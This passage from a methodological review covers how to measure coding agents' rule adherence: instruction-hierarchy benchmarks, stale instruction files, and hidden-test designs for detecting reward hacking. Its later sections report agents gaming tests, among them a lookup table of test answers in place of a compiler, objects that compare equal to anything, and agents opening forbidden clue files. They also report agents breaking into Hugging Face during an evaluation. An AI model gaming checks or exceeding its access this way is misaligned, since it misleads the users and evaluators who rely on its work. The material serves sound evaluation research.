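$$\text{PAR} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2},$$

where $R_1$ is the share of responses that follow only the higher-priority rule and $R_2$ the share that follow only the other. PAR, the priority adherence ratio, leaves out responses that satisfy neither rule. A model that follows the higher-priority rule 8% of the time, the other 2% and neither 90% would score 0.8, so a study should report all three shares alongside the ratio.

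### Ranking five places in Harness-IF

With more than two places, a researcher needs a way to combine many head-to-head results. The Bradley-Terry model, which can also rank sports teams from their match results, gives each place $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}.$$

Two places of equal strength each win half of the conflicts between them. Only differences between strengths matter, so researchers usually set the strengths to add up to zero.

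Huang and colleagues used this model in a pilot separate from the main Harness-IF benchmark. They wrote four pairs of conflicting style rules, ran them on nine model builds, and used scripts to determine which rule the agent followed. Half of the 916 runs had the rules in one arrangement, and half had them swapped. Errors spoiled 27 runs, which left 889 with a clear winner.

| Place | Strength | Average rank over nine builds |
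|---|---|---|
| Project file | +0.65 | 2.22 |
| User's message | +0.60 | 2.22 |
| System prompt | +0.57 | 2.22 |
| Tool description | −0.53 | 3.78 |
| Skill description | −1.29 | 4.56 |

A project file's strength is 1.94 higher than a skill description's, so the model predicts that the project file wins about 87% of their conflicts. It also predicts that a tool description beats a skill description about 68% of the time. The top three places are too close to separate. Their average ranks are identical partly by coincidence, and the pilot doesn't show that they have equal authority.

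The gap between the top three and the other two is better supported. It appears in both arrangements and in each of the four rule pairs analyzed alone. When Huang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the builds and rule pairs, 96.5% of the samples gave the same order, ignoring order within the top three. But four pairs allow only 35 different samples of pairs, so this figure is weaker evidence than it appears. All four pairs also concern style, so a conflict over running tests or deleting files might turn out differently.

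Only six of the nine builds reproduced the order on their own. Each build had about 99 usable runs, or roughly ten for each pair of places, so chance could easily change the order in one of them. But if all nine shared the pooled strengths, chance would change the order in only about one build in twelve, so three exceptions suggest that some models rank the places differently.

The researchers also finished all the runs in one arrangement before starting the other. If a provider updated a model in between, swapping the rules would no longer exactly cancel the model's preference for one rule's content. Each arrangement gives the same order by itself, so an update probably didn't cause the result.

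Huang and colleagues point out that the order doesn't match a simple recency effect, since the user's message comes last in the prompt but only ties for first. Position can still matter, though. An instruction's source fixes its position, message role and label all at once, so Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, built 1,080 scenarios to vary these separately. The first of two conflicting lines won 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, depending on the model and setting, but only 23% to 63% when they were in different messages.

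In tasks that involved using tools or writing files, a policy at the start of the system message also won less often than the same text sent first as a labeled user message. The Harness-IF pilot therefore shows where instructions tend to win as harnesses currently deliver them, but not whether they win because of their position, role or label.

### Conflicts with a prescribed answer

Unlike the Harness-IF pilot, other benchmarks assume that instructions in some places should override those in others, and they score the agent on whether it follows the higher-ranked source. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranks system messages first, then user messages, conversation history and tool output. In one of its nine tasks, the system message tells the model to extract the verbs from the user's text, and the correct response is a list of verbs even though the text contains a request to translate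 it into Spanish.

IHEval has 3,538 examples and three settings. The reference setting puts all the instructions in one user message, the aligned setting spreads compatible instructions over several sources, and the conflict setting makes them incompatible. These are the average scores for three of the models, all from 2024:

| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
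| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

The aligned setting measures how much of the drop comes from spreading instructions over several messages. Llama lost 13.5 points in this setting, where the instructions don't conflict. With only the other two settings, the whole 78-point drop would have seemed to come from the conflict.

Wording also affected which instruction the models followed. On the text-generation task, models averaged 28.3 when both instructions had mild wording. Stricter wording for the higher-ranked instruction raised the average to 50.6, while stricter wording for the lower-ranked one reduced it to 10.4. A conflict probe should therefore use equally strong wording for both instructions, or it may measure the effect of wording instead of rank.

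A wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model followed only the lower-ranked instruction. In the extraction, generation and classification tasks, models did so in 61% of errors, but in 19% they followed both instructions at least in part. For example, one model extracted the verbs and then gave them in Spanish.

Newer models do much better on tests of this kind. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations and found overall compliance between 32.9% and 97.8%. On average, models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with the user. They kept to the user's task in 69.6% of conflicts with instructions hidden in tool output, such as a README that a coding agent had opened. In control scenarios without a conflict, the averages were 96.6% and 98.3%, respectively.

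Compliance depended heavily on the content of the system prompt's rule. Models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time but a ban on all tools only 53.2%. A single score for how well a model respects the system prompt would hide this difference. A model can also pass many of these tests by refusing the task, since it can obey a prohibition without finishing the work.

### A written rule against existing code

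Coding agents often face a conflict between a rule and existing code that does things differently, rather than between two instructions. In October 2026, Zhu, Xu and colleagues studied this in *Precedent or Intent?* by asking agents to add an endpoint, which is an address that returns data, to a small web application. The new endpoint could, for example, return a task's ID as a number or as a string. The hidden tests accepted either form, so they measured whether the code worked, while a separate script recorded which form the agent had chosen.

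With no relevant code to copy, agents almost always made the same choice. In the ID task, for example, all 60 runs returned numbers. But when all six existing endpoints used the form that agents didn't prefer, agents followed the code in 359 of 360 runs, counted across six such choices.

The researchers also set two groups of files against each other by writing the three task endpoints in one form and the three project endpoints in the other. Agents adding a task endpoint nearly always copied the task files. They used the less conventional form in 347 of 360 runs when the task files used it, and in 13 of 360 when the project files did. The prompt in these experiments asked agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, so the results don't show how strongly code influences an agent without that request.

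Zhu and colleagues then made all six endpoints use one form and tested ways to get the other. They counted a joint success when the agent's code passed the hidden tests and used the requested form:

| Joint successes out of 15 | No guidance | Written rule | Code example | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID format, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| ID format, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Response format, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
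| Response format, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total out of 60 | 0 | 59 | 38 | 60 |

The paper concludes that written rules redirect agents more reliably than examples do, but the gap comes entirely from Sonnet, which followed the code example in only 8 of its 30 runs. GPT-6 Sol followed it in all 30.

The comparison also changes two things at once. The written rule named the required form and said that it took precedence over the existing code, while the code example only showed the form. Sonnet may have ignored the example because it was an example, or because it came without a statement that it should override six existing files. Two more arms would separate these explanations: the rule without the priority statement, and the example with it.

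Xu and Wu's study of stale files suggests that agents often follow a rule without being told that it takes priority. Claude Code introduces the project's instruction file with a statement that its contents override default behavior, but Codex CLI adds no such text. The file also contained no statement that its rules took priority over the code, yet Codex followed the file over the contradicting code in 93.9% of choices.

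Statements of priority have had mixed results in other experiments. In IHEval, a paragraph explaining the order of authority made no noticeable improvement. Geng and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet which of two rules to prefer, and its adherence to that rule rose from 20% to 44%. When they also labeled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2", adherence reached 77%. A statement of priority may work better when the model can easily tell which instructions it refers to.

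Zhu and colleagues also tested a rule in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. The existing code returned plain data, and a rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md told the agent to wrap the data under a single key. Joint successes rose from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120. Agents had also returned plain data by default in the small application, so the rule probably had to overcome both the existing code and the default. That makes the result more impressive, but the test covered only one choice in one direction.

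### Stale instruction files

A rule that contradicts the code may be a deliberate change of direction or a leftover from an earlier version of the project. Agents seem to follow it either way. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written coding standard and working code that did the opposite, and the agents followed the standard on every contested decision in all 39 trials.

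In some of these trials, the standard required the better practice, such as storing money as whole cents, and the code used the worse one. The researchers then swapped the two practices. Agents still followed the standard and wrote money calculations with rounding errors, so good judgment about code can't explain why they followed it in the first trials.

Mohammadi and colleagues also ran an arm with no standard. Agents chose the better form in 100% of decisions when the standard agreed with the code, 33% when they had only the code, and 0% when the standard asked for the worse form. So an outdated standard was worse than none. Xu and Wu couldn't make this comparison because every run in their experiment included the stale project file.

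Their larger set of conventions shows that the result depends on the kind of choice being tested. Both agents usually followed the file on 14 of 16 kinds of choice. On the other two, how to store money and how to handle configuration, Claude Code followed the file less than half the time. Testing only those two would have suggested that Claude Code usually follows the code instead.

Xu and Wu attribute the file's influence to how the harness delivers it. The model receives the file as an instruction but the code as output from a file-reading tool, and developers train models to give tool output less authority. This would explain why Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Researchers could test this directly by moving the outdated line to a document that the agent opens itself, so that the line also arrives as tool output.

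The sentence that reversed the agents' behavior changed little besides priority, since the project file and the code stayed the same. But it also asked the agent to report every inconsistency it found, which may have made the agent compare the file and the code more carefully. Claude Code was already noticing the conflicts, so the statement of priority probably caused most of its change in behavior. Codex had mentioned them in only 2 of 80 runs, so the request to report them could have had more effect on it.

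### When nothing opposes the rule

The main objection to conflict probes is that winning a staged conflict doesn't show how much a rule matters in ordinary use. In the Harness-IF pilot, skill descriptions lost most of their conflicts. In the main benchmark, where rules don't deliberately oppose one another, agents followed rules in skill descriptions 78.6% of the time and rules in the system prompt 73.6%. Tool descriptions, second from last in the pilot, had the highest rate at 83.1%. These rates don't rank the places where rules were written, because each place held different rules, but they show that agents can usually follow rules in a place that tends to lose conflicts.

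A rule can also override conflicting code yet have no effect when there is no conflict. For example, agents might well follow a rule that requires numeric IDs even when the project's code uses strings. In a project without such code, the rule would change nothing, because Zhu and colleagues' agents returned numbers in all 60 runs without being told to.

Precedence also matters more when conflicts are common. By the pilot's estimates, moving a rule from a skill description to the project file would raise the chance that an agent follows it over a conflicting rule in a tool description from about 32% to 76%. If 2% of sessions contain that conflict, the move raises overall adherence by about 0.9 percentage points. That increase could be well worth having for a rule against deleting production data, but for a naming convention the developer might gain more by making the rule clearer.

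Staged conflicts also force the agent to choose, whereas an outdated line in a real project may be irrelevant to the agent's task. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three outdated lines from active open-source projects. Two models were run on 22 bug-fixing tasks with each line left outdated, corrected or removed, for 732 runs in total. Agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated procedure for adding a component in about two-thirds. They never acted on an outdated code location, because the tasks didn't require it.

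Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run under all three versions. Unlike a wrong coding convention, a wrong path usually produces an error that the agent can recover from. The stale test command, which pointed to a folder that no longer existed, did the clearest harm. With it, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected command, and in 19 of 40 runs its first check of the fix ran no tests.

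Mohammadi and colleagues recommend deleting an outdated convention file rather than leaving it in place. For this test command, deleting the line saved Sonnet no tool calls, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests itself.

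## Objectives hidden from the agent

Many instructions specify a result that a script can check, such as "make the failing tests pass" or "keep test coverage above 90%". Coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests. A developer who asks for 90% presumably wants tests that catch bugs, but an agent can exceed 90% with tests that run the code without checking what it returns. A script that scores adherence would still give this agent a perfect score.

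To detect the problem, a researcher needs a second measure that is closer to the real aim and hidden from the agent. For the coverage rule, the researcher could plant 50 bugs in the finished code and count how many the agent's tests catch. For a rule about passing tests, the second measure is usually a hidden test suite. Earlier experiments used hidden tests only to score task success, whereas this design compares their results with the visible measure.

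Reward hacking means raising a measure without doing the work it stands for. Researchers who train models study it with the same pair of measures. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), for example, a lenient evaluator sets the reward and a strict one only audits the results.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this comparison. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent has to write a whole system, ranging from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent gets a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and a visible test suite that it can run as it works.

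Each visible test checks one feature. In the SQL database task, separate tests cover selecting rows, joining tables and grouping results. The hidden tests combine features, as in a query that joins two tables, groups the result and then filters the groups. The specification warns that the system will face combinations like these. Over all 30 tasks there are 1,779 visible tests and 2,783 hidden ones. If $V$ is the share of visible tests that a program passes and $H$ the share of hidden tests, the gap is

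$$\Delta = V - H.$$

Zhao and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models, for about 2,000 runs in total. An outer loop repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its program. Two of the three loops used the visible score to select which version to keep or build on.

Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but hidden scores were often far lower. Claude Code's average gap between the two was 43 to 48 points, depending on the loop. The largest gaps grew with the size of the system. The 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference code. The worst-case gap was 21 points for systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length is only a rough guide, though, because it accounts for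 about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

The clearest case of gaming came from the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers instead of compiling. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the outer loop selected the table because its visible score was higher.

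### Harder tests or gamed tests

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, because a program that meets the specification should pass both suites. But a program can fall short of the specification without the agent gaming the tests, and tests that combine features are harder to pass.

Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, and errors in different features are independent. It passes 95% of the tests that need one feature but only 81% of those that need four (0.95⁴), a gap of 14 points. For tests that need ten features, the gap is 35 points. If larger systems have more features that must work together, the gap would grow with system size even without cheating.

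Several of the study's results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit gaming. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if they lacked the skill to make features work together. When the researchers read a sample of the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Much more often, the agent had written each feature as a separate piece that couldn't share information with the others. For this reason, one SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say the agent wasn't deliberately cheating in such cases, but they still count the gap as reward hacking.

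Zhao and colleagues also added combined-feature tests to the visible suite. If agents had neglected combinations only because no visible test covered them, this should have closed the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. They conclude that some combinations are hard to implement. The SQL result is also less reliable than it looks, because that task has only 11 hidden tests and 26 points is about three of them.

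The most direct evidence comes from a compiler that wasn't developed against SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a different test suite, the GCC torture tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The agent wasn't working from the visible tests, so gaming them can't explain the 14.5-point gap.

Most of this gap comes from 61 hidden tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. The compiler passed over 97% of the tests on valid programs, so at least 43 of its roughly 50 failures were on those 61 tests. Zhao and colleagues see this as the same problem in another form, since the torture tests contain only valid programs and the compiler did well on exactly what they cover. That is a reasonable criticism of the torture tests, and the result also shows that SpecBench's gap can come from a kind of requirement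 that the visible suite leaves out, not only from failures to combine features.

A small gap can also be misleading. Some of the compilers in the study had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all and failed both suites. *Countdown-Code* (2026) avoids this by calculating the rate of reward hacking only among solutions that pass the visible tests. It identifies hacking with a monitor that checks the code for values copied from the visible tests or for hardcoded answers, rather than treating a hidden-test failure as proof.

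Restricting the count in this way can make the two arms of an ablation hard to compare. If an instruction helps the agent pass the visible tests on harder tasks, the two arms' rates describe different sets of tasks, much as runs that opened a skill differ from runs that didn't. Researchers should therefore also report hacked solutions as a share of all runs.

### The difference between two gaps

SpecBench gave every agent the same objective, so it can't show how much of the gap that objective caused. An instruction ablation can. The researcher runs the same tasks with and without the instruction, scores both arms on both suites, and compares the gaps. Here is an invented example for the instruction "All tests must pass before you finish":

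| | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| With the instruction | 98% | 78% | 20 points |
| Change | +8 points | −2 points | +10 points |

Someone who saw only the visible tests would keep the instruction. The hidden tests suggest that it made the programs slightly worse. Writing 1 for the arm with the instruction and 0 for the arm without it, the change in the gap is

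$$\Delta_1 - \Delta_0 = (V_1 - V_0) - (H_1 - H_0).$$

If the hidden tests are always 10 points harder, those 10 points are part of both gaps and cancel when one gap is subtracted from the other. The researcher doesn't need to know how much harder the hidden tests are.

The cancellation is exact only if the difference in difficulty is the same in both arms, and it may not be. For example, a program's visible tests might each need one feature and its hidden tests three. If an instruction raises the success rate per feature from 30% to 50% without any gaming, the visible score rises by 20 points and the hidden score by about 10 (from 2.7% to 12.5%), so the gap grows by about 10 points. If the rate per feature instead rises from 60% to 90%, the gap shrinks by about 21 points.

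When the visible score is already around 90%, real improvement should usually narrow the gap between the visible and hidden scores, so a gap that widens at that level is better evidence of gaming. The evidence is stronger still if the visible score rises while the hidden score falls, because improving the same features can't lower the hidden score. Chance can lower it, though, and confirming a 2-point drop would take a great many runs.

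Developers should use the hidden score to decide whether to keep the instruction. If the instruction had raised the visible score to 98% and the hidden score to 84%, the gap would still have grown by 4 points, but most developers would want to keep the instruction.

Both arms should have the same visible tests in the repository and differ only in the sentence. Removing the tests along with the sentence from the baseline arm would mix the effect of the sentence with the effect of having tests to run. A third arm could state the aim instead of the measure, for example "Implement the whole specification; the tests cover only part of it."

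*Every Model Cheats* (2026) has data of this kind from 23 hacking exercises, which agents attempted under a baseline prompt and two alternatives. The study separates passes that involved cheating from clean ones. Under the baseline prompt, 78 of 210 passes across all the models involved cheating. Two models show why both measures are necessary:

| Exercises out of 23 | Baseline prompt | Second prompt | Third prompt |
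|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all passes | 19 | 20 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, clean passes | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all passes | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, clean passes | 7 | 3 | 9 |

For Opus 4.8, the second prompt increased passes by only one but clean passes by 12, so the ordinary score would have missed nearly all of the benefit. The second and third prompts both closed the gap completely, but Opus solved six fewer exercises under the third, so reporting only the gap would have made the two prompts look equal. Gemini's changes are small enough to be due to chance, although it attempted to cheat on 70% of the exercises under the second prompt, compared with 30% under the baseline.

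A hidden measure can also be too insensitive. In an earlier experiment included with Zhao and colleagues' paper, agents tried to speed up 43 small routines for graphics processors. The visible measure was the speed of the routine alone, and the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The researchers labeled a result as reward hacking if the routine got faster but the training didn't. But if a routine takes up 2% of the training time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, which measurement noise could easily hide. Some of the 73.8% of results labeled as reward hacking may have been real improvements.

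The experiment also tested adding an instruction for the model to check whether its search was exploiting the benchmark. When each visible improvement triggered this check, the rate of apparent hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. When the check followed a random 10%, 15% or 20% of steps, the rates were 81.6%, 61.5% and 79.9%. I see no obvious reason why checking after 15% of steps would work better than after 20%, so the benefit needs replication on new tasks. On ten algorithm problems, checking after each improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

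### Tests that contradict the specification

Another way to deal with difficulty is to make honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses a language model to edit the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the specification. If the specification requires a function to return 4 for some input, a "one-off" edit changes the test to expect 5. A "conflicting" edit keeps the original test and adds a second that expects 5 for the same input. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate is the cheating rate.

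The benchmark has 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench (a set of short algorithm problems) and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with both kinds of edit. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that the edited tests failed on both the known solution and the unchanged code. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off edits and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They had no known solutions for the LiveCodeBench problems, so they couldn't check those in the same way.

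Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the LiveCodeBench problems with conflicting tests. All four told the agent not to modify the tests.

- Prompt A asked it to follow the specification and pass all tests.
- Prompt B asked only that it follow the specification.
- Prompt C also asked it to look for flawed tests and explain them, and said that a correct implementation mattered more than passing them.
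- Prompt D told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to shape the code to pass the tests.

GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the problems under prompts A and B. Under prompt D, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. On the original, solvable problems, success rates did not differ significantly across the four prompts. Measuring only ordinary task success would therefore not have revealed the prompts' effect on cheating.

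The cheating rate differed little between prompts A and B, and it stayed above 85% under B even though B doesn't mention passing the tests as a goal. The agents could see the tests and got feedback on failures, which seems to have been enough to keep the rate high. Deleting "all tests must pass" from an AGENTS.md may therefore do little if the model already treats passing tests as its goal. Prompt D differs from B in several ways, so the drop in cheating under D is hard to attribute to a single sentence. Removing D's sentences one at a time would show which of them are needed.

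The prompt mattered less on larger tasks. On the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% under a strict prompt similar to D and on 66% under a looser one similar to B. For Claude Opus 4.1, the rates were 50% and 55%, a difference that could be due to chance. Letting agents submit a phrase that asked for human help and ended the run worked better for some models. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less. An instruction like this also needs testing on solvable tasks, where an agent might give up too soon. Zhong and colleagues found a relatively small loss of performance on such tasks.

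In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that an obviously impossible task leaves an agent unsure what the user expects. This objection applies most strongly to prompt A, which asks for two things that can't both be done. An agent that satisfies the tests has chosen one of two conflicting instructions, as in a conflict probe. Some of the drop from prompt A to prompt D may therefore come from a clearer request rather than greater honesty.

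The way agents passed the conflicting tests is harder to excuse, because a confused but honest agent would be unlikely to use the same methods. These tests expect different outputs for the same input, such as 4 and 5, which no ordinary function returns. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed one such pair by returning an object that compared as equal to any text, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed another with code that counted calls and returned a different answer on the second.

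### Prompt effects on newer models

ImpossibleBench tested models from 2025. The closest figures for later models come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On a different set of impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 45.0% of cases with no special prompt and 37.5% with a prompt against hacking. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 37.5% to 20.0% with the prompt. On impossible tasks that required using a computer's graphical interface, the prompt lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%. Opus 4.6's rate on these tasks was higher with the prompt, at 31.6% compared with 24.0% without it.

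CheatBench, from September 2026, includes newer models and avoids tasks that look impossible. It gives agents difficult work in ten categories and leaves a clue to a dishonest shortcut. In one task, the agent has to work out where someone took a photograph, and the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Reading the metadata is allowed, but opening the file counts as cheating. Phan and colleagues ran four agents with the original prompts and then with one of two reminders added at the end:

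| Average cheating score | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 47.4% | 46.0% | 36.7% | 74.9% |
| "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work." | 4.2% | 16.3% | 22.0% | 79.6% |
| "Don't cheat!" | 2.8% | 13.1% | 17.0% | 58.9% |

The instruction "Don't cheat!" nearly eliminated cheating in one model, but another still cheated most of the time. Its effect also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Fable's cheating rate fell from 100% to zero on office work but only from 92% to 60% on mathematical research. Gemini's increase under the first reminder came entirely from office work, where its rate rose from 40% to 100%.

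A prompt change that doesn't mention cheating can also have a large effect on how often agents cheat. Phan and colleagues reran another researcher's chess evaluation, in which agents could secretly consult a chess program. The original prompt said that the evaluation measured their ability to beat the best chess algorithms. When the researchers changed this to playing "with other players", the share of games in which GPT-6 Astra consulted the program fell from 90% to 15%, and Fable's fell from 30% to zero. Each figure comes from 20 games, but both drops are too large to be due to chance. An instruction that sets an unreachable target, such as 100% coverage on code that tests can't exercise, might encourage cheating in the same way.

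These experiments measure how often agents cheat, but not whether their honest work improves. In CheatBench's jigsaw task, for example, the checker rejects the true number of pieces, so no honest agent can pass. A developer choosing an instruction needs to know whether an agent that stops cheating solves the task properly or fails it. Opus 4.8 failed more often under the third prompt in *Every Model Cheats*.

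### What makes a hidden test valid

A hidden test has to check something the specification requires. Otherwise an agent can do everything the developer asked and still fail, and the gap will measure missing information. SpecBench's tests for invalid programs are fair only if the specification makes clear that the compiler must reject them. Researchers can check a specification by giving it to a careful programmer who hasn't seen the hidden tests and asking what the system should do in each tested case. If the programmer can't tell, the researchers should drop the test or add the requirement to the specification in every arm.

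A reference solution should pass both suites, as those in SpecBench do. Passing proves that the tests don't contradict each other, but whoever wrote the reference may have made the same unstated choices as whoever wrote the tests. A second solution, written from the specification alone, is a stronger check. The hidden suite should also fail programs that don't meet the specification. ImpossibleBench's runs on unchanged code check this, and a researcher could add a deliberately gamed program, such as a lookup table of the visible tests' answers.

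The researcher has to freeze both suites before the first run. Suppose the researcher reads the programs from the arm with the instruction, notices careless error handling and writes hidden tests for it. Those tests will count against that arm, even if the other arm has just as many faults that no one looked for. The visible suite must also stay unchanged, so the researcher has to restore its original files before scoring, as in Khatri's experiment.

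Finally, the agent must not be able to reach the hidden tests or their answers. These should stay outside its environment until it has stopped, and its access to the project's git history and the internet should be restricted as in the experiments above. Snorkel AI (2026) reports that agents that recognize a benchmark tend to look for existing solutions. Claude Fable 5 showed signs of recognizing the benchmark in 49% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR concluded that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

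Public tests may not stay hidden even if the researcher withholds them from the agent. Of the 299 hidden tests for SpecBench's C compiler task, 150 come from the GCC torture suite, which anyone can download. The separately developed compiler had already passed the whole suite, so its developers had used about half of the hidden tests.

Hidden scores can also leak through the developer. A developer who keeps the instruction wording with the best hidden score is using the hidden tests much as SpecBench's outer loop used the visible ones. The final comparison needs hidden tests that were not used to choose the wording.

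## Scoring rule adherence and task success separately

Hidden tests show whether an agent's finished work is good, but not whether the agent followed a particular rule. If the hidden score falls after a developer adds a rule, following the rule may have hurt the work, or the agent may have ignored the rule and done worse by chance. Researchers can separate these cases by scoring both outcomes for every run, which puts each run in one of four cells:

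| | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule followed** | The rule helped, or at least didn't prevent success | The rule got in the way, or the task was too hard either way |
| **Rule broken** | The task didn't depend on the rule, or the tests don't check what the rule protects | Breaking the rule caused the failure, or the agent was struggling anyway |

Each cell has more than one explanation, so a single run can't show what effect the rule had. The researcher needs a separate table for each rule in each arm, because an agent can follow one rule and break another in the same run. Zhu and colleagues' joint success rate counts only the top-left cell. If that rate is 40%, the agent may be ignoring the rule or failing the tasks, and the two problems need different fixes.

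Adherence and success can move in opposite directions. *SWE-IF* (2025) added non-functional instructions, such as coding style rules, to programming problems. Models then passed fewer functional tests, and the loss grew with the number of instructions. When models edited their code over several turns, they followed more of the instructions but broke more working code than when they wrote it in one turn. With five instructions and several turns, all but two models lost more than 5% of their original pass rate on one of the two problem sets. Repeated editing may cause some of that loss, since every extra turn is another chance to break something. An arm with the same number of harmless edits would measure how much of the loss comes from editing alone.

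### An unchanged average that hides two effects

Suppose a developer tests the rule "Run the full test suite before you finish" on 100 tasks. To keep the example simple, assume that the agent always gets the same result on a task when its instructions are the same. These are the (invented) results:

| | Solved | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule, ran the full suite | 18 | 12 | 60% |
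| Without the rule, didn't run it | 42 | 28 | 60% |
| With the rule, ran the full suite | 54 | 36 | 60% |
| With the rule, didn't run it | 6 | 4 | 60% |

The rule raised adherence from 30% to 90%, and the agent solved 60 tasks in each arm. The success rate is the same in every row, so running the suite seems to make no difference. Matching the two arms task by task gives a different picture:

| | Solved without the rule | Failed without the rule |
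|---|---|---|
| **Solved with the rule** | 50 | 10 |
| **Failed with the rule** | 10 | 30 |

The rule changed the result on 20 tasks. A developer reading the logs might find that the agent passed ten more tasks because the full suite exposed bugs that it then fixed, and failed ten others because the suite was so slow that it ran out of time. A narrower rule, such as "Run the full suite unless it takes more than ten minutes", could keep the gains without the losses and raise success to 70%. A developer who saw only the unchanged average would probably delete the rule.

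Agents vary between runs, so even a rule with no effect on success could produce ten changes in each direction. Repeating each task in both arms is the most direct way to check whether the rule caused the changes. The adherence scores provide weaker evidence but require no extra runs. The agent's use of the full suite changed on 60 tasks and stayed the same on the other 40. If the 20 changed results were noise, and the two groups of tasks were equally variable, about eight of the 20 would be among those 40 tasks. If none were, the rule would be the more likely cause.

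### Which opportunities count

An adherence rate is the number of times the agent followed a rule divided by the number of opportunities to follow or break it. For example, an agent given the rule "Update the migration when you change the database schema" might change the schema in 10 of 100 sessions and update the migration in 4 of those. Its adherence is 40%, but counting the other 90 sessions as compliant would raise that to 94%.

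Excluding runs with no opportunity creates a different problem in an ablation, because the rule can change how many opportunities arise. Say the 40% comes from the baseline arm. With the rule, the agent changes the schema in only five sessions and updates the migration in four of them. Adherence doubles to 80%, but only because the agent changed the schema less often. It wrote no more migrations than before. This would be visible if the report gave, for each arm, the number of runs in which the agent followed the rule, broke it or had no opportunity to do either.

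Huang and colleagues report that agents in Harness-IF followed a rule 29,176 times, broke one 8,440 times and had no opportunity to do either 2,320 times. Another 168 results were partial and are excluded from the rates here. The adherence rate is 77.6% if the cases with no opportunity are left out, 78.9% if they count as compliant and 73.1% if they count as violations.

Harness-IF also adjusts for failures that share a cause. If an agent never creates a required file, it would fail every rule about that file's contents. Harness-IF counts only the most serious of these failures and treats the other rules as having had no opportunity to apply, so that one omission doesn't count many times. As a result, an agent can fail several rules by writing the file badly but only one by never writing it.

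Automatic checks tend to count irrelevant cases as compliance. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* used a language model to write a checking script for each instruction in real projects' files, then ran the scripts on agents' commits. Such scripts usually look for a violation and report compliance if they find none, so a commit that changes only a YAML file would pass a Python naming rule. The researchers therefore ran each script only on commits that touched a relevant type of file. Even with this filter, a Python commit that adds no names can pass the naming rule.

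Their scripts also check whole files, not just the changed lines, so they may count existing violations against the agent. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring the code before and after the agent's edit and taking the difference.

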